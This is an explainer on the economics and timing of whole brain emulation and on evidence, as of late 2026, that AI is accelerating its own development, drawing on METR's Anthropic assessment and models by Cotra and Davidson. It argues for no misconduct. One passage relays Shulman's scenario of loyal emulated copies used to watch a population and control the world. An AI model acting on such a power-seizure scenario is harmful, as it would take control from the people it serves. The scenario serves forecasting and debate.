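Every row below uses the same amount of computing:

| Emulations | Speed | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 109.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 |

Emulation speed matters more as available computing grows. With 100 times as much computing, 10,000 emulations at normal speed would still take just over ten years, while 100 emulations at 100 times normal speed would take about ten weeks.

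Hanson (2012) applies this to management in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*. In a firm of 341 people where every boss has four subordinates, the top three levels contain 21 bosses, who spend much of their time meeting with one another. One emulated boss running 21 times as fast could replace them all for the same computing cost. Subordinates would speed up briefly whenever they met with this boss.

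Hanson assumes that cost is proportional to speed, up to about ten million times the brain's speed. djbinder expects a ceiling of about five times. On a 20,000-chip machine, each chip needs about 11 microseconds to update its neurons for one 0.1-millisecond step. That fits into the 20 microseconds available at five times the brain's speed, but not into the 10 available at ten times. More chips would shorten the calculation but raise the price and add communication between chips.

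Memory breaks the identity at low speeds too. The synapse data fill 3 to 5 petabytes however slowly the emulation runs, so running it at a tenth of the brain's speed doesn't free nine-tenths of the chips. Between normal speed and five times normal speed, the extra speed is almost free. (djbinder's central figure may be too low. At 80 gigabytes per chip, 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips, unless programmers can compress the data.)

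Copies of one person also know the same things and tend to have the same ideas. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected this to put them at a disadvantage in creative work.

### What if the computer isn't the last thing to arrive?

An emulation needs a fast enough computer, a good enough scan and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. For AI in general, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines whether it matters which is ready last, the hardware or the software. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises the argument and extends it to emulations.

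If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation will run on about the largest machine anyone can afford. No computing power will be left for a second copy, so the emulated population can grow only as fast as computers improve. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, leaving more computing power than one emulation needs (a hardware overhang). People could then run many copies, or very fast ones, almost immediately.

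Suppose that 1,000 of the world's top machines can each run exactly one real-time emulation in year 0, that their owners spend the same amount on computing every year, and that the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years.

| Year | Emulations the machines could run | Share of nine million human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 32,000 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1 million | 11% |
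| 26 | 8.2 million | 91% |

The emulations would match the world's research workforce, taken here as nine million people, after a little over 26 years. By djbinder's estimate, the 1,000 machines would already use half the world's AI chips. If each emulation ran at five times the brain's speed on the same hardware, the wait would fall to less than 22 years. It would fall to about ten years if total computing grew 2.5-fold every year, which is the growth rate for 2027 in the forecast that djbinder uses.

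The table applies whichever technology comes last. If the scan and the neuroscience are ready in year 0, the emulated workforce grows gradually through every row. If they are ready only in year 26, there are no emulations before then, but about eight million can start work as soon as computer owners load the software. In that case the popular claim is nearly right, because a working simulation of a human brain at full speed would bring a sudden break. But the cause would be the scan or the neuroscience, since computers would already have been fast enough for 26 years.

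A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book, explains why emulation might arrive abruptly when most technology improves in small steps. Researchers would be copying a finished design, and tools that were almost good enough to copy it would yield nothing.

An overhang already looks likely if djbinder's level of detail is sufficient. Renting the hardware for one emulation would cost about $350 million a year, which a large government or company could afford today, but nobody has the necessary brain scan or neuron models. If the first human emulation arrives in 2048, in line with Schons's guess, and computing prices halve every two years until then, an hour of real-time emulation would cost about $20, and today's spending would support about four million emulations.

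The overhang could disappear if emulation required finer detail. If an emulation had to track the chemicals inside cells, it would need 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second by the emulation roadmap's estimate. Making up the difference would take roughly another half-century at the same rate of improvement.

### Sandberg's 100,000 scenarios

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how often each technology would come last. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the outcomes. For each of 100,000 scenarios, Sandberg's program drew:

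- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on the electrical state of neurons' membranes;
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion;
- a future curve for computing power per dollar, fitted to a random resampling of historical data and levelling off eventually;
- a date within 30 years when serious research on scanning begins, and the time it then takes, typically about ten years;
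- the time neuroscience takes from the same starting date, with a much wider spread.

Emulation needs hardware, neuroscience and scanning, and it arrives when the slowest of the three is ready. The median arrival date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was ready last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never became good enough.

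Sandberg also calculated how many emulations $1 million would buy on the day emulation became possible, because he thought an emulation at about that price could compete with a human worker. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, the answer had to be between 0.001 and 1, because the project had just spent its whole budget on one emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the most common results were below 1,000, but a long tail reached several billion and even 10<sup>16</sup>, which is more than a million emulated people for everyone alive.

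That tail deserves little weight. It depends on projections of computing power per dollar whose 90% range for 2100 reaches 3 × 10<sup>52</sup> operations per second. Sandberg cites a limit of 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second for each kilogram of a computer that stores its bits in single atoms. Even at that limit, one dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of computer to reach the top of the range. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take such cases.

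The order of events also depends on the data and the curve fitted to it. When Sandberg used an older set of computing prices, neuroscience came last in 51% of successful scenarios and hardware in 32%. When he fitted a plain exponential curve to the original data, the median date moved to 2115, hardware was generally last and the overshoots were mild. The research times are his own guesses, so the percentages can't show which order is more likely, but they do suggest that a large overhang is a serious possibility.

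Energy could also limit the number of copies. Most of the scenarios needed far more power per emulation than a brain uses, and some needed more than the world's electricity production at the time. Even if such an emulation ran at the brain's speed, there might not be enough power to run a second one.

### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month or week depends on cheap copies of simulated people. In his 2012 talk he pointed out that factories can make machines quickly but nobody can make workers quickly, and that a worker with 1,000 machines produces little more than a worker with 500. If factories could also make substitutes for workers, this limit on growth would disappear.

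Emulations would have to be very cheap for the stock of capital to double every month. If owners reinvest everything they earn, capital doubles in about 0.7 times the period it takes to earn back its cost, so the whole stock of computers, factories and power stations would have to pay for itself in about six weeks. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour and does $200 worth of work in that time would never pay for itself.

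In 1994 Hanson considered how cheap copying would affect wages, using the example of an emulated contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living, and a lender pays for the copy's hardware in return for a share of its earnings. Even if most emulated lawyers refuse such offers, the few who accept can keep copying themselves until fees fall to the lowest level that any of them will work for, at which point many contract lawyers could be copies of one woman.

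He expected some delay at first. Emulations could read quickly, but people learn most jobs by working with colleagues, and the first colleagues would be ordinary humans.

Econlib quotes Hanson's later conclusion that competition would push wages down to nearly the full cost of the hardware that runs an emulation. People who live on wages would lose their livelihoods, though Hanson thinks those who own land or shares could do very well. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, however, describes wages rising at first, while computers do only a few jobs and make people more productive at the others, and possibly falling later as computers take over most jobs.

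His book *The Age of Em* assumes that emulations are cheap to make, so its forecasts apply only once that is true. That could be decades after the first real-time run if hardware is the last requirement to be met.

Once growth picked up, it could be very fast. Kling (2008) quotes Hanson's estimate that, if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable break from past trends, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. Kling, also an economist, doubts that emulation is possible at all, because a brain learns to catch a baseball by living in a particular body. One of his readers gave the good answer that the copied brain has already lived in that body. *Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?* argues instead that emulated workers who could collect most of the sun's energy would change the world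 too much for Hanson's standard economics to apply.

### How sudden, and who would control it?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints a 2008 blog argument between the two, with guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try emulating a brain once a billion dollars bought a 1% chance of success. He thought the first working emulation would be expensive, and that its makers would fairly easily cut the cost by several orders of magnitude before further savings became harder to find. He couldn't see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead, because information would leak and a success would attract enormous investment in rivals.

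Shulman thought the leader could pull away by copying its own engineers. He wrote the process as

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \, e(s)$$

Here $s$ is the number of researcher-years spent improving the emulation software, $h$ is the amount of hardware the project has, and $e(s)$ is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Better software means more researchers, who improve the software further. Shulman expected an intelligence explosion if the project had enough hardware.

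Suppose a project has taken 10,000 researcher-years. A human staff of 1,000 would need ten years to double that total, but a million emulated engineers could do it in less than four days if they could divide the work perfectly. In a summary of his paper with Shulman, Sandberg wrote that 10,000 researchers working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 working for ten, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last.

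The million engineers would also need computers to run on. Shulman supposed that a government would hand over much of its country's computing, enough to run "many millions of copies" at real-time speed. That is plausible if there is a large hardware overhang. With djbinder's 2,000 emulations, which would use every AI chip in the world, the same doubling would take five years at normal speed. Hanson's leaky, competitive race therefore looks more likely than Shulman's runaway leader if hardware is the last requirement for emulation to be met, and less likely otherwise.

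Hanson also objected that a firm using emulations in its own laboratory gives up the money they could earn elsewhere, and that rivals can spend their own wealth on research. Miller added that rivals with good prospects could borrow what they needed. Shulman replied that the only firm that knew how to make cheap emulations would get far more research for its money. Shulman's reply seems right for as long as the method stays secret, but Hanson doubted that would be long.

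Yudkowsky thought Hanson's scenario wasn't a singularity in Vinge's or Good's sense, "just more of the same but faster". But he thought it was unstable, because anyone who could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane would understand them well enough to make them smarter. He also didn't expect huge numbers of fast, clever emulations to let ordinary people go on owning and trading them.

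Shulman and Hanson disagreed most sharply about power. Shulman described a state that scans a few loyal experts, tests copies of them exhaustively and regularly restores them from old backups so that their values can't drift. These copies could watch the population, run the army and eventually control the world. Hanson called such comments "crazy paranoid rants" and said copies would quarrel, as twins do. He saw emulation as a cheaper way of working that firms and nations would adopt for profit, like other technologies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, later argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups might override human values, but might also help solve problems that need worldwide cooperation.

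Miller doubted that people would wait for emulations to become cheap before reacting. He imagined a first emulation that takes ten seconds to do one second of thinking and runs on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, rented for about a thousand hours. It would be useless as a worker, but everyone would expect the price to fall. Governments might then spend trillions of dollars on an emulation race, years before emulations dominated the economy and perhaps before any ran as fast as a human brain.

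## Could an intelligence explosion come before real-time brain simulation?

Yes, and that order looks more likely than the reverse. Nobody has emulated a human brain at any speed, but AI systems that don't copy the brain now write most of the code at some leading laboratories and have proved major conjectures that had been open for decades.

The time available for an intelligence explosion to come first depends on what counts as a brain simulation. A randomly wired network the size of a human brain could run in real time in the early 2030s, so an explosion would have to begin within about five years to come before it. Schons guesses that a working human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, which would leave about two decades.

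### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

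METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores of unreleased models rule out the alternative explanation of a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the models Anthropic has released could fit either pattern.

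The figure of two is quite sensitive to method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. It's also unclear how far progress on tasks with clear answers carries over to messier work.

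A self-feeding loop requires AI to be causing the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff don't seem to have set out to find this result, though. Mowshowitz writes that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

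### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and AI's help is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. "Normal" means both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

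On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its expectations for later models and on how fast its work was advancing overall, and specifically said that the decision didn't rest on the performance of current models. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't name the later models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold.

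The announcement is therefore a forecast, though it comes from people with much better data than outsiders have. There is good reason to let forecasts count, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic admits that it has in the past noticed an acceleration only after it happened. Measurement from outside isn't getting easier either, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn about METR's own tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

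Anthropic may even have reached the threshold by July. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already met the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. The difference between 1.97 and 2 may matter for Anthropic's policy, but it has little bearing on whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because a rate of progress that doubles once and then stays the same is just faster ordinary progress.

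### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

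Then, in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. The term here meant AI helping to build its successors. This is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the help had only just begun to show. An index tracked over time seems better evidence than a remark in an interview, but it can lag behind events, as Anthropic warns about its own data in its filing.

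AI could write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research much. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, considers the case where the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, instant coding can at most double their output. They may also use AI to code and try out more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

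### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the pace of the researchers. AI capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to contribute three units a year for the total to double from two to four.

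Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which the two are about equally important:

$$\text{research output} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment computing}}$$

Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour if computing stays the same. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour, and Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much.

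Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about 12-fold. That agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and METR's previous research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Cotra compares the effect to a time-warp bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Emulated researchers would have to run ten times faster than real time (a real-time factor of 0.1) to provide the same benefit. If Cotra's guess is right, Anthropic already gets this benefit from ordinary people and language models.

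### When does a speed-up become an explosion?

An explosion needs the rate of progress to keep rising. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether this could happen through software alone, with computing held fixed. He divides the loop into three links:

- better AI supplies more research labour;
- more labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on experiments;
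- more effort produces better AI.

Suppose that each time AI software doubles in quality, total research effort grows by a factor $e$, while the next doubling becomes harder by a factor $h$. Each doubling then takes $h/e$ times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if $e$ is larger than $h$.

In the hardware loop, the doublings got shorter as long as each took less than twice as much work as the last. The limit is stricter for software when experiments matter. If a doubling in quality doubles the supply of AI labour, and Cotra's square-root formula holds, then $e$ is only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The first doubling in the table takes six months.

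| Each doubling is harder by a factor of | 2nd doubling | 10th doubling | All ten | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.1 months | 1.4 months | 2.7 years | infinite after 3.3 years |
| 1.41 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | steady exponential growth |
| 1.7 | 7.2 months | 31 months | 13 years | slower and slower |

All three cases look similar at first. In the last one, AI does all the research and still produces no explosion.

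Davidson thinks recent events have moved the odds towards the first row. A moderate improvement in AI seems to have brought a large increase in research labour. If each doubling in quality quadrupled the labour, $e$ would be 2 instead of 1.41. Some of the recent progress also came from AI becoming easier to improve, especially through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which suggests a lower $h$. But the two explanations compete, so anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up has to attribute more of it to AI becoming easier to improve.

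#### Running out of experiments

Davidson is less sure about the second link. Some economists argue that research can't speed up unless labour and computing both grow faster. He thinks a doubling of progress, with no matching acceleration in computing, rules out the strongest version of that view. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later.

The next table compares Cotra's formula with a model in which a quarter of the research has to wait for experiments and the rest speeds up in proportion to labour.

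| Labour | Research output, square-root formula | Research output, a quarter has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 4.0 |

Cotra guesses that labour today is ten times its original level. At that level, nobody could use the data to tell the two formulas apart. With another tenfold increase, output triples again under the first formula but is close to its ceiling under the second. So even if METR has measured the acceleration at Anthropic perfectly, we can't infer from it which formula is right. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

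Davidson also raises the possibility that some of the best algorithms work only in larger training runs. AI researchers with fixed hardware could then not discover or use them, however fast they worked.

More revenue could fund more experiments. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that frontier AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had data for. The total could accelerate like this even if neither of the main companies did. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. The acceleration is therefore not clear evidence of a feedback loop, and this source of it will end once Anthropic dominates the total.

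### What does fast writing show?

Language models already write much faster than people. At 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, a model writes a 2,000-word memo in about a minute, while a typist at 40 words a minute needs 50 minutes just to copy it.

This shows that a machine can outpace people at an intellectual task without simulating a brain. A language model has no real-time factor, because there is no simulated brain time to divide by. But it doesn't show that the model thinks 50 times faster than a person in general. Chatbots could write at such speeds years before they could do useful research, and a fast answer saves no time if somebody has to spend a day finding the mistake in it. On a hard problem, a model may also write out a lot of reasoning before it answers, and then have to wait for an experiment, as a person would. The time it takes to finish the job is a much better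 measure than the speed at which it writes.

### Two kinds of forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

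They used several methods, including these:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| extend the labour gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

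The first three dates leave out any further acceleration from automation, which makes them conservative in one respect. The dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most of the evidence comes from one company. The last date, February 2027, is especially hard to trust because the model behind it was recently wrong, and the forecasters haven't been able to settle why. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in their forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, the speedup they now infer from METR's report.

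The group has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By their own account, they then underestimated progress in late 2026.

Davidson agrees that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is less confident that an explosion will follow, writing that it "still could go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

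Dettmers is far more sceptical. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* he predicts that the physical limits of computation will keep AI from reaching general intelligence. The METR report counts against this prediction, since it found an acceleration that faster growth in training compute can't explain. But scarce computing also limits how many experiments researchers can run, so his argument still gives some reason to expect the second column of the research output table to flatten sooner.

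### Will emulation arrive in time to matter?

djbinder, whose estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation set the price of an hour's emulated work, thinks emulation will almost certainly come too late to affect the arrival of advanced AI. The post expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation. Spending on the scale of today's AI industry could bring emulation forward, but djbinder doesn't expect anyone to spend that much.

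Even an emulation that arrived in time would have to compete with much cheaper AI. The chips it needs could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier language model. A model can write the 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, which costs about a million times as much. The comparison is unfair for tasks that language models still do badly, but djbinder expects purpose-built AI to overtake people on almost all cognitive work, leaving emulations useful mainly where someone specifically wants a human mind.

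Brain emulation would be more likely to come first if governments agreed to stop AI development before an intelligence explosion and kept the ban long enough. djbinder considers this unlikely, and the agreement would also have to allow brain research to continue.

### Could AI build the emulation?

AI could also come before emulation and make it possible. It could trace neurons through brain images, correct the maps and design experiments, which would remove some of the worst bottlenecks in brain research. It couldn't speed up the chemistry much. djbinder describes cutting a human brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, then treating, swelling and photographing each one over four or five days. Finishing in a year would take around 16,000 microscopes, and finishing in three months would take about four times as many.

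The scan also has to record the right things. Cutting up the brain destroys it, so if the team missed an important molecule, it couldn't go back for it. The team would therefore want to test the whole process on at least one mouse first. To learn how synapses change over hours and days, researchers might have to grow neurons in dishes, where they take one to three months to mature. djbinder estimates that all these steps would be finished about six months after human-level AI arrives if everything works the first time, and more realistically after over a year.

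A year or two is still very fast for brain research. If human-level AI arrived in 2030 and somebody paid for the scan, a human emulation might run in 2031 or 2032, more than 15 years earlier than Schons guessed. Real-time brain simulation would then be a product of advanced AI, and possibly of an intelligence explosion already under way.

Brain research could also speed up AI. A project that worked out how the brain learns, but hadn't yet mapped a whole brain, would have findings that AI developers could use, so it might help start an intelligence explosion before it produced an emulation. djbinder expects the effect to be tiny, because neuroscience contributes little to current AI progress, and estimates that spending an extra $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.
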